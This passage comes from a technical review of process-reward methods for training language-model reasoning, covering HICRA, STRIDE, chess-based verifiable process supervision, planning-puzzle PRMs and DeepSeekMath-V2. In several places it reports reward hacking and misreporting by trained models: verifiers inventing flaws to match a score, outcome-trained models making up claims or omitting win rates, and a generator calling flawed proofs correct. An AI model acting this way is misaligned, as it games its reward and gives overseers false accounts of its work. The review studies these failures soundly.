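- *Semantic entropy* applies the same formula to how often the model uses each strategic gram. Four phrases used equally often give 2 bits. If one phrase accounts for 70% of the uses and the other three for 10% each, the figure is 1.36 bits.

In the first phase, the perplexity of execution tokens falls sharply and then levels off. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to calculate reliably, since one error can spoil a whole solution. In the second phase, semantic entropy rises while traces get longer and accuracy improves, but the calculations that follow a given planning phrase stay about as varied as before. They conclude that progress now comes from exploring more varied strategies. On this account, the "aha moments"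 in which a model starts to revise its own work, as R1-Zero did, are discoveries of new strategies.

At most three of the eight models clearly showed both phases. The first phase was short or absent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and in two image models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and MiMO-VL-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already calculate well. Llama-3.1-8B went through the first phase but never began to vary its strategies, and its accuracy stagnated and then fell.

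The measures are also indirect. Low perplexity shows that a model is confident in its arithmetic, not that the arithmetic is correct. Semantic entropy counts phrases, so it can rise when a model words the same idea in more ways. Longer traces also have more room for unusual phrases.

A third factor could therefore be driving phrase variety, length and accuracy together. The theory of training in *The Implicit Curriculum* (Huang, Wen and Chi, 2026) suggests one. When a model trains on problems of mixed difficulty, it learns the easier ones first, and these make the harder ones learnable. If harder problems need longer solutions with more cases and checking, varied planning phrases would be a by-product of solving them. The theory does not cover planning phrases, so this is only a possible alternative.

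### How HICRA changes the advantage

HICRA starts from a version of the GRPO advantage that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It then changes the advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$ of token $t$ in attempt $i$ as follows:

$$\hat A^{\text{HICRA}}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \hat A_{i,t} + \alpha\,|\hat A_{i,t}| & \text{if } t \text{ is a planning token} \\ \hat A_{i,t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

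With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used in the experiments, a planning token gets 20% more credit in a successful attempt and 20% less blame in a failed one.

Suppose attempt A at the fence problem reads "We need to find the length of the fence. 2 × (3 + 6) = 18. So 18 × 2 = 36." The other three attempts use the same words with their own calculations. "Need to find" and "so" are both on the list. Half of the attempts reach the right answer, so the starting advantage is +0.5 for each correct attempt and −0.5 for each incorrect one.

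| Attempts | "need to find" and "So" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (right answer) | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| C and D (wrong answer) | −0.4 | −0.5 |

B's planning words get the same extra credit as A's, although B then confuses area with perimeter. HICRA only redistributes credit from an outcome reward and does not check whether a plan is sound.

The formula also has a built-in bias. "Need to find" appears in all four attempts, so it has no connection with success, and its GRPO advantages add up to zero. Under HICRA they add up to +0.4. This happens because the extra term is never negative. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the average bonus for a planning token that is unrelated to success is

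$$\alpha \cdot 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.036 when $p = 0.1$. It is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. HICRA therefore gives the policy a small incentive to use listed phrases, whether or not they help.

Wang and colleagues want this effect because they expect it to make the policy explore more strategies. But it makes their evidence harder to interpret. They report that HICRA keeps semantic entropy higher than GRPO does, and the formula would produce some increase in planning language even if the plans got no better. When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on summed PRM scores, it wrote only plans and never carried them out. The outcome reward limits this danger, because such a policy would get wrong answers and lose credit.

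### Gains over GRPO

The scores below are percentages. Each is this report's average of the results Wang and colleagues give, taken over six mathematics benchmarks for text models and four benchmarks for image models.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | HICRA | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 72.7 | 74.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking mode off) | 45.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 | +2.9 |
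| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4 | 38.5 | 42.2 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 | 22.5 | 23.0 | +0.5 |
| MiMO-VL-7B-Instruct (images) | 54.5 | 55.4 | 59.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (images) | 39.6 | 44.3 | 45.3 | +1.0 |

The gains are fairly consistent across the Qwen text models. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.1% with HICRA and 68.5% with GRPO. (The paper gives this gain as 5.4 points, but its own scores make it 4.6.)

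HICRA hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did worse with HICRA than with GRPO on two of the six benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the failure and describe the training as unstable. They think exploring strategies is counterproductive for a model that can't reliably carry out its plans.

HICRA's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base may contain a copying error. On four of the six benchmarks, HICRA has the same scores, to one decimal place, as ORZ, a separately developed training method in the same table. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Their averages are also close, at 42.2 for HICRA and 42.0 for ORZ.

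### Did better planning cause the gains?

Wang and colleagues checked their phrase list by removing a random 30% of it and redrawing the training curves. The curves hardly changed, so the two-phase pattern does not depend on the exact list. This doesn't show that the phrases express plans, because a list of common connecting words would probably pass the same check.

They also had GPT-4o sort failed attempts by their main cause. Errors of planning and strategy fell more during training than other errors did. This is better evidence than the phrase counts because it concerns what the model tried to do, though it relies on GPT-4o's judgement. But it is about reinforcement learning in general, and is no reason to think that planning words need extra credit. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors, which include calculation mistakes, did not fall at all. This does not fit well with the claim that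 models first learn to calculate reliably. Wang and colleagues suspect that the calculations improved but poor strategies still led to wrong answers.

In another comparison, encouraging variety in every token did not work as well. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Base was 34.5%, below plain GRPO, and the traces became much longer. The team also found that most planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens where the model is least certain, but fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens are planning tokens.

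The HICRA experiments lack an important control, a run that gives the bonus to random tokens or to equally common phrases unrelated to planning. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a related control on GRPO, multiplying each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 51.1%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary GRPO. Uneven credit alone therefore does not seem to help, which slightly favours HICRA. But random weights do not give a bonus to a particular group of words, so this control does not show whether the planning phrases matter.

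Li and colleagues also describe an intervention, which is needed to support a causal claim. They replace a single token in a correct solution with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and check whether the answer is still right. In attempt A, changing "need to find" to "have to find" would probably make no difference. Changing the plus sign in 2 × (3 + 6) to a multiplication sign would give a cost of 72 dollars, unless the model corrected the mistake.

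Li and colleagues used this test to check their method, which gives more credit to tokens that strongly affect the model's predicted answer. In the trace they display, these tokens are mostly symbols that the result depends on, while stylistic words score low. The method beat GRPO by 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and colleagues report no such test of their planning phrases. Zhang warns in his survey against treating a plausible meaning as a causal contribution, and HICRA selects its tokens without measuring their effect on the answer. The tokens that matter most may also differ by task. According to *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), the outcome in agents depends mostly on a few decisions about actions.

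### Tests by other teams

Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, trained three models with HICRA as a comparison for their own method. HICRA's average gains over GRPO were smaller than in the original paper:

| Model | Original gain | Gain in STRIDE's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.1 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8 (base version) | +0.4 (instruct version) |

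This is not an exact replication. Zhao and colleagues used different training problems and limited responses to 2,048 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed at least 16,000 tokens of context. A short limit leaves little room to abandon one approach and try another, which is where HICRA should help most. Zhao and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, their results suggest that HICRA's benefit depends a lot on the training setup.

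They also found that right and wrong solutions share many of the same frequent reasoning words. STRIDE therefore scores each phrase $g$ by how much more often it occurs in successful attempts than in failed ones:

$$S(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid \text{right}) + \delta}{P(g \mid \text{wrong}) + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero, and STRIDE caps very large scores. STRIDE adds the score to the advantage only where the model was uncertain. In the fence example, "need to find" occurs in every attempt and scores log 1 = 0, so the bias in HICRA's formula disappears. STRIDE's averages were 2.2 to 2.7 points above HICRA's. STRIDE's scores still measure correlation, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase associated with success may not have caused it.

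HICRA did worse than GRPO on geometry problems that require the solver to add lines to the diagram. In *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), a model trained with HICRA solved 24.3% of them completely, compared with 22.1% after imitation training alone and 27.4% with GRPO. The GRPO run also included an extra reward for using the added lines, so the two results are comparable only if the HICRA run included it too. These problems illustrate the difficulty with stock phrases, because the plan that matters is a specific construction, such as joining two particular points.

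### Crediting strategies more directly

Two later methods try to credit the strategy itself. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, aim for variety among correct solutions. They sort the correct attempts at a problem into groups using 27 kinds of cue, such as "Case 1", "substitute" or a square-root sign, and shift credit towards the rarer groups. If seven correct attempts fall into groups of four, two and one, GRPO gives the groups 57%, 29% and 14% of the positive credit, while the new rule gives them 38%, 33% and 29% before some final adjustments. The method improved results on AIME problems, most reliably when the model had many tries at each one. Cao and colleagues treat the cues only as rough signs that solutions differ, and don't claim that the cues identify a plan.

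*From Outcomes to Strategies* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURE, a method that scores the plan itself. SURE extracts a solution's high-level strategy, such as the choice of theorem or the division into subgoals. A separate reward model uses only this strategy to estimate how likely a given model is to reach a correct solution by following it. Training combines that score with rewards for correctness and format.

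SURE's score measures how useful a plan is, just as Math-Shepherd's labels measure how useful a step is. "Multiply the sides" is a useful plan for the 3 by 6 metre field, though a reward model trained on many fencing problems should learn that it usually fails. The reward model also stays fixed while the policy trains, which makes the kind of reward hacking seen in the Berkeley tests possible.

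## Steps checked by a program: planning puzzles and chess

In some domains, a program can judge a reasoning step exactly. Planning puzzles are the simplest case, because their rules determine which actions are legal and a solver can find which ones lead to the goal. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) used puzzles to label nearly a million steps without human annotators, sampled completions or a language model judge, then trained PRMs on the labels. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used program checks directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, mainly on chess.

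### Labels from a planner

Pisano and Navigli's puzzles are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for classical planning. A PDDL puzzle lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and the possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment.

A variant of the earlier puzzle has a red block on a blue one and a green block beside them on the table. The state includes facts such as on(red, blue), on-table(green) and clear(red), the last meaning that nothing is on top of red. The goal is now to have blue on red and red on the table, and the shortest plan still has two actions.

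A planning program called Fast Downward can find a shortest plan from any state of these puzzles, or establish that there is none. This makes it possible to sort every action into one of five levels:

| Level | Reward | Example as a first action |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable: the rules forbid it | 0 | Move blue onto green (red is on top of blue) |
| Dead end: the goal becomes unreachable | 0.25 | None here, since every move can be undone |
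| Backtracking: the best plan now has to return to an earlier state | 0.5 | Move green onto red |
| Suboptimal: legal, but in no shortest plan | 0.75 | Move red onto green |
| Optimal: in at least one shortest plan | 1 | Move red to the table |

Dead ends occur in puzzles such as Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.

To build the dataset, a program tries several random actions, including illegal ones, in the starting state and records the level of each. It then takes the optimal action and repeats this until it reaches the goal. A template turns each action into a sentence. The dataset has 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems across eleven kinds of puzzle.

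The scale scores both correctness and usefulness, giving 0 to steps that break the rules and ranking legal steps by how useful they are. In the Game of 24, the opening 7 − 5 = 2 would earn 0.25, because the arithmetic is right but 24 is then out of reach. Unlike Math-Shepherd's labels, the planner's labels don't depend on how well a particular model finishes the solution, so a wrong step can't earn a good label by luck. The spacing of the levels is still a choice, since nothing in planning theory justifies scoring a dead end half as high as backtracking.

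### How much the planning labels helped

Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on the human labels in PRM800K or on the Math-Shepherd data, first alone and then mixed with an equal number of planning examples. They also trained the Qwen team's released PRM further on planning data. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first wrong step, before and after adding the planning data. MR-Ben covers mathematics, logic and four sciences, including medicine. Rooms, which Pisano and Navigli kept out of training, is a type of puzzle in which an agent has to turn off lights and every door breaks after one use.

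| Model and other training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen's released PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench. This is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd row, which improved by 45%. The average gain in F1 is 4.6 points, and no other row gained more than 2.4 points.

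Math-Shepherd's labels left the most room for improvement because they make a PRM far too lenient. On MATH problems, the PRM trained on them alone accepted 96.8% of flawless solutions but found the first error in only 20.0% of flawed ones. Adding the planning data changed these figures to 88.9% and 34.7%. With PRM800K, the gains came mostly from easier problems. The Qwen model's score rose from 70.4 to 77.3 on GSM8K but fell from 53.2 to 51.6 on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection.

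Training on puzzles about blocks and ferries surprisingly helps a PRM judge biology reasoning. Pisano and Navigli suggest that the PRM learns from the puzzles to check whether each step's preconditions hold. In a sample of 100 cases, they found that PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching solutions that set up the problem wrongly, for example by adding a constraint that isn't in the question.

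Part of the gain may come from training on more data. The mixed training sets were twice as large, and no run used an equally large set without planning data. Training on planning data alone did not work, averaging 18.4 on ProcessBench. Pisano and Navigli attribute this to the data's stiff template sentences.

Other methods are better at finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 85.2 on ProcessBench for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it labels the steps. Training rewarded the model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions.

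Pisano and Navigli trained scorers but no policy, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on these scores would reason better or whether the scores would withstand reward hacking. The Qwen team's PRM collapsed in the Berkeley tests despite a very good ProcessBench score.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write whole plans for planning puzzles, with rewards from a plan-checking program called VAL. A legal plan scored 1 if it reached the goal and 0.1 if it did not, while a plan with an illegal action scored −0.1. One version of the model had already learned, by imitating solved puzzles, to produce valid plans for 82.9% of new problems of ten familiar kinds. Training with VAL levelled off after half as many passes through the data as imitation needed. No version of the model produced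 a valid plan on either of two unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. An exact checker ensures that the reward is correct, but the model may still learn only patterns specific to the puzzles it trained on.

### A chess trace that a program can read

Most reasoning is free text, which a program can't reliably parse. In *verifiable process supervision* (VPS), Kim and colleagues therefore first teach the model a fixed format.

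A template turns analysis by Stockfish, a strong chess engine, into a written trace for each of 10,000 chess positions. Each trace covers the engine's three best moves and lists what each move captures, whether it gives check or forces mate, how play might continue, who is ahead and by how many pawns, and the chance of winning. It ends with the move that has the highest win rate. Training the model to imitate these traces teaches it the format but only a little about judging positions.

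Reinforcement learning then uses positions from about 50,000 chess puzzles. A program extracts the claims from each trace and gives seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Claim | What earns full credit |
|---|---|
| Capture | The right piece and square, or rightly claiming no capture |
| Check | Rightly stating whether the move gives check |
| Mate | The right number of moves to a forced mate |
| Continuation | The engine's own line, with earlier moves counting for more |
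| Pawn score | Within 0.1 pawns of the engine |
| Win rate | Within 0.1 percentage points of the engine |
| Choice of move | Picking the analysed move with the highest stated win rate |

Numerical claims can earn partial credit. If a stated win rate is $d$ percentage points from the engine's, the score between 0.1 and 10 points is

$$r = 1 - \frac{d - 0.1}{10 - 0.1}$$

and beyond 10 points it is zero. A trace that claims 85% where the engine gives 82% scores 0.71.

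The total reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ is for following the output format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ is for the chosen move, $r_k$ are the seven scores, and $w_k$ are weights that add up to 1. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. The reward for the move is a small neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after it, so a good second choice still earns something. This part of the reward is learned and can be wrong.

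The weights change during training. For each kind of claim, the program keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of recent scores and sets

$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right)$$

with a minimum so that no claim drops out. The constant $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult claims. With $T = 1$, a claim averaging 0.1 gets 2.2 times the weight of one averaging 0.9. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell from one-seventh to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 updates. The weight for continuations, the hardest claim, rose to 0.24.

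Adaptive weights helped only modestly in the standard setup, but they helped more when the model had first imitated a million traces. In that case, the average win-rate error was 18.7 percentage points with adaptive weights and 22.0 with fixed weights.

VPS checks each claim separately but adds the results into one score for the whole trace, so under GRPO a false claim in a mostly accurate trace can still receive positive credit.

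### Better moves, worse reasoning

Kim and colleagues compared VPS with GRPO that rewarded only the format and the move, starting both from the same imitation-trained model. Accuracy is the share of test positions in which the model found the best move. The positions had 27 legal moves on average. Win-rate error runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Win-rate error | Continuation overlap | Consistency |
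|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.961 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.721 |
| Then VPS | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.978 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| Then VPS | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.985 |

Outcome training more than doubled accuracy but made the traces much worse. VPS reached the same accuracy and made the traces better than they were after imitation training.

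The outcome reward does not depend on whether win rates are accurate, so it does not train a policy to keep them accurate if the policy can choose moves without them. Some traces produced after outcome training contain a made-up "forced mate in 10" after a move that gives check. The Qwen model also began to repeat itself, and the number of different moves it analysed per position fell from 2.2 to 1.6.

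Kim and colleagues interpret the Llama model's consistency of 0.312 to mean that nearly 70% of its moves contradict its own analysis, which is probably too strong. They score a missing win rate as the largest possible error, and they mention that outcome-trained models often omit win rates. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ended outcome training with a win-rate error of exactly 1.0 and a consistency of 0, although it still discussed almost three different moves per position. It had most likely stopped stating win rates altogether. Missing win rates give a reader less to check, but they don't mislead the reader the way a contradiction does.

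The decline also occurs in other tasks and formats. In 2022, DeepMind found that a fifth of one outcome-trained model's correct answers came from reasoning with faulty steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task with program-checked answers. To test whether a trace contains enough information to reach its answer, they removed the answer and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. If the two guesses agree, the trace counts as sufficient. Outcome training lowered sufficiency on 17 of the 40 tasks. A second measure, how much the model's own answer depends on the trace, fell on 19.

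Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model did not need to reason in writing on these tasks, so outcome training could raise accuracy without improving the trace.

Yu and colleagues also found that imitating a few good traces before reinforcement learning largely prevented the problem. Kim and colleagues' models had imitated 10,000 traces and still got worse, possibly because the chess format required claims that the models could not make accurately and did not need. Outcome training does not always damage the reasoning, but these results give little reason to expect it to preserve parts of a trace that don't help with the answer.

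### Do the gains go beyond what VPS rewards?

The measures in the chess table are nearly the same as the rewards in VPS, so improvement on them was to be expected. The improvement is still meaningful, because the test positions were new and a stated win rate closer to Stockfish's is more accurate whether or not training rewarded it. Consistency is weaker evidence, because a trace full of wrong numbers counts as consistent as long as the model picks the move with the highest number.

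For a more independent assessment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rate traces from 1 to 5, comparing VPS with an outcome-trained model of about the same accuracy.

| Average of three judges | Qwen3-8B, outcome | Qwen3-8B, VPS | Llama-8B, outcome | Llama-8B, VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.50 | 2.86 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| Completeness | 2.30 | 3.24 | 1.86 | 3.32 |
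| Clarity | 2.43 | 3.75 | 1.99 | 3.39 |
| Fluency | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.16 | 3.73 |
| Overall | 2.58 | 3.42 | 2.27 | 3.27 |

All three judges rated VPS higher overall for both models. A human annotator's ratings of 50 traces agreed well with Claude Opus 4.6's.

But the judges were told to ignore the accuracy of the numbers when rating relevance and completeness, so they were not really testing whether the claims were true. For clarity, they were told to treat win rates and pawn scores as signs of a clear trace, and VPS's format includes both. The outcome-trained models in this comparison had never learned that format, because Kim and colleagues wanted to see what outcome training produces without it. VPS's higher ratings may therefore come largely from the imitation stage. Ratings for the imitation-only model would have helped to settle this. Relevance, which depends most on whether the analysis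 fits the position, improved much less than completeness or clarity.

Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model to provide the process reward. During training, GPT-4o-mini rated every trace on the same four qualities, including clarity and completeness, and the policy received these ratings along with the reward for its move. According to two other judges, the traces did not become clearer or more complete. GPT-4o gave them an overall score of 2.25, compared with 3.42 for VPS, and Gemini gave them 2.65, compared with 3.50. Both scores are below the 2.71 that each judge gave the model trained on outcomes alone.

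Its traces often read like someone thinking aloud, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini mistook this style for careful reasoning. The judge also added about 25% to training time, compared with about 3% for VPS, excluding the engine analysis the team had prepared in advance. GPT-4o-mini is a small and old model, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger judge could do.

### Checking the arithmetic in word problems

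The most convincing sign that VPS does more than raise its own scores comes from a smaller experiment with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The program checked whether each calculation in the trace was right and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion. Kim and colleagues also trained versions with only one of these checks.

| Training | Right answers | Right calculations | Answer matches trace |
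|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Outcome reward, no imitation | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.647 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Imitation, then calculation check only | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Imitation, then consistency check only | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Imitation, then VPS with both checks | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Each check improved something it did not measure. After training with only the consistency check, 86.3% of the calculations were right, compared with 65.8% after outcome training. After training with only the calculation check, the answer matched the trace 81.7% of the time, compared with 62.1%. Perhaps a model whose answer must follow from its trace also benefits from getting the trace right.

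With outcome training, the share of correct calculations in this experiment rose slightly, from 0.638 to 0.658. The paper's abstract describes a loss of arithmetic correctness, but the share fell only in a separate test with the base version of the model, from 0.669 to 0.618.

The checks also miss an important kind of mistake, which is misunderstanding the problem. In the fence problem, both of attempt B's calculations are right and its answer matches the trace, so B gets full marks. Attempt D loses marks for its answer but none for its steps. Of the three flawed attempts, only C contains a calculation that the program would reject. The program can't check whether a fence follows the perimeter or the area, because it has nothing to compare that choice with. A chess engine doesn't have this limitation for the claims it covers, because it evaluates the position itself.

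These checks also do not establish faithfulness, though Kim and colleagues found that altering the stated win rates changed the chosen move in 94% of positions after VPS, compared with 42% after outcome training.

### Domains without an engine

Few subjects have a program like Stockfish, but Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used a similar method in *Beyond Outcome Verification* to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. Published guidelines break this task into questions. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to groups, the model must determine whether the article reports the assignment method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. Fixed rules convert the four answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

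The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = w_t^{n}\, s_t^{n} + w_t^{l}\, s_t^{l}$$

where $s_t^{n}$ scores whether the model asked the right question, $s_t^{l}$ scores its answer, and the two $w$ are fixed weights. The total adds up the steps and a reward for the final rating. As in VPS, GRPO then applies a single advantage to the whole attempt.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding step checks to outcome training raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.9% on the main test set, and from 56.8% to 60.7% on reviews from other publishers. Two learned judges used in place of the program gave 78.2% and 76.8%. The paper describes these judges as an improvement over outcome training, but both scores are lower than the 81.5% from outcome training alone. With step checks and no outcome reward, accuracy was only 40.2%.

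The final rating followed from the model's own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36% to 51% for general models that were only prompted to use the format. Pronesti and colleagues don't report this figure for the outcome-trained model, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the step checks.

The bigger difference from chess is that the program, though exact, compares one model's answers with another's. Experts had rated the trials but had not answered the individual questions in the form that training needed, so Llama 3.1 405B supplied those answers after being given the correct rating and told to justify it. Two students checked 20 of the resulting traces and judged 96.7% of the labels correct.

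Formal logic offers a firmer standard. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or undecidable given some premises. The model writes a proof of the statement, a proof of its opposite, and an argument that neither follows. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, tests the two proofs. The advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

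$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{G} + \lambda \sum_r M_{i,t,r}\, A_{i,r}^{L}$$

where $A_i^G$ reflects the final answer and format, $A_{i,r}^L$ reflects the quality of part $r$, and $M_{i,t,r}$ is 1 if the token belongs to that part and 0 otherwise. A sound proof can therefore earn more credit than a faulty one in the same attempt, which neither VPS nor the medical method allows. Average gains over the strongest baselines were between 1.83% and 6.39% for three models. The full system can also repair a failed proof up to three times when answering. Lean checks proofs against a formal translation of the premises, and a proof from mistranslated premises can still pass.

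*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* assigns rewards to individual proof commands, and these step rewards outperform outcome rewards in most of the settings it tests. For agents, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes a common interface for checkers from different domains. These checkers score only intermediate products that can be verified independently, not the rest of the agent's reasoning.

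## Proofs graded by a trained verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

A program can check reasoning exactly only when the reasoning follows a fixed format, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training problems but returned to them in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs and learns from the grades of a trained *verifier*, a language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it.

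### Why an answer check fails for proofs

A proof problem usually states its own conclusion. If the task were to prove that the fence costs 36 dollars, all four attempts at the fence problem, and even a page with no reasoning, could end with "36 dollars" and pass a check of the last line.

Training on problems with final answers doesn't seem to teach a model to judge proofs. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *LeanPRM*. After 500 updates with a final-answer reward, the model solved 47.5% of its validation problems, up from 30.0%, but the share of proofs in which it judged every step correctly stayed at 48%.

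### A verifier that lists flaws

DeepSeek's verifier receives a problem, a proof and general marking rules, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of the proof's flaws, then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0.

The problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, which supplied 17,503 of them. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a sample. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

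$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the response contains both an analysis and a score and 0 otherwise.

### Checking the checker

This reward has a loophole. The verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws that justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, which it calls a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses to provide the training data. The verifier's reward then became

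$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second checker's rating of the analysis: 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a mathematician has given attempt B a 0 because it confuses area with perimeter. If the second checker makes no mistakes, three possible analyses would earn the following:

| Flaw the verifier lists | Its score for B | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
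|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 computes the area | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 × 2 is not 36 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Some improvement was to be expected, because the second checker rated the analyses and the verifier had trained on that checker's ratings.

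The last row of the table shows a limit of the method. DeepSeek instructs the second checker to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors, so the checker catches invented flaws but not overlooked ones. Only the score reward penalises an overlooked flaw, and only if the reference score is right. An analysis that finds one of two fatal errors can also earn full marks.

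### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The model that writes the proofs, the *generator*, starts as a copy of the verifier. The simplest reward for it would be the verifier's score. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it follow each proof $Y$ with an assessment $Z$, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

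$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, which is also $R_Y$, and $s'$ is the score that the generator gives itself.

Suppose the generator submits attempt B as its proof and the verifier gives it 0. If the assessment admits that step 1 computes an area and scores the proof 0, the reward is

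$$0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times (1 - |0 - 0|) \times 1 = 0.24$$

If the assessment declares the same proof perfect, the reward is

$$0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times (1 - |1 - 0|) \times 1 = 0$$

A proof with a minor gap, which the verifier scores 0.5, gets a reward of 0.62 if the generator's self-assessment identifies the gap and 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1, so fixing a flaw always earns more than reporting it.

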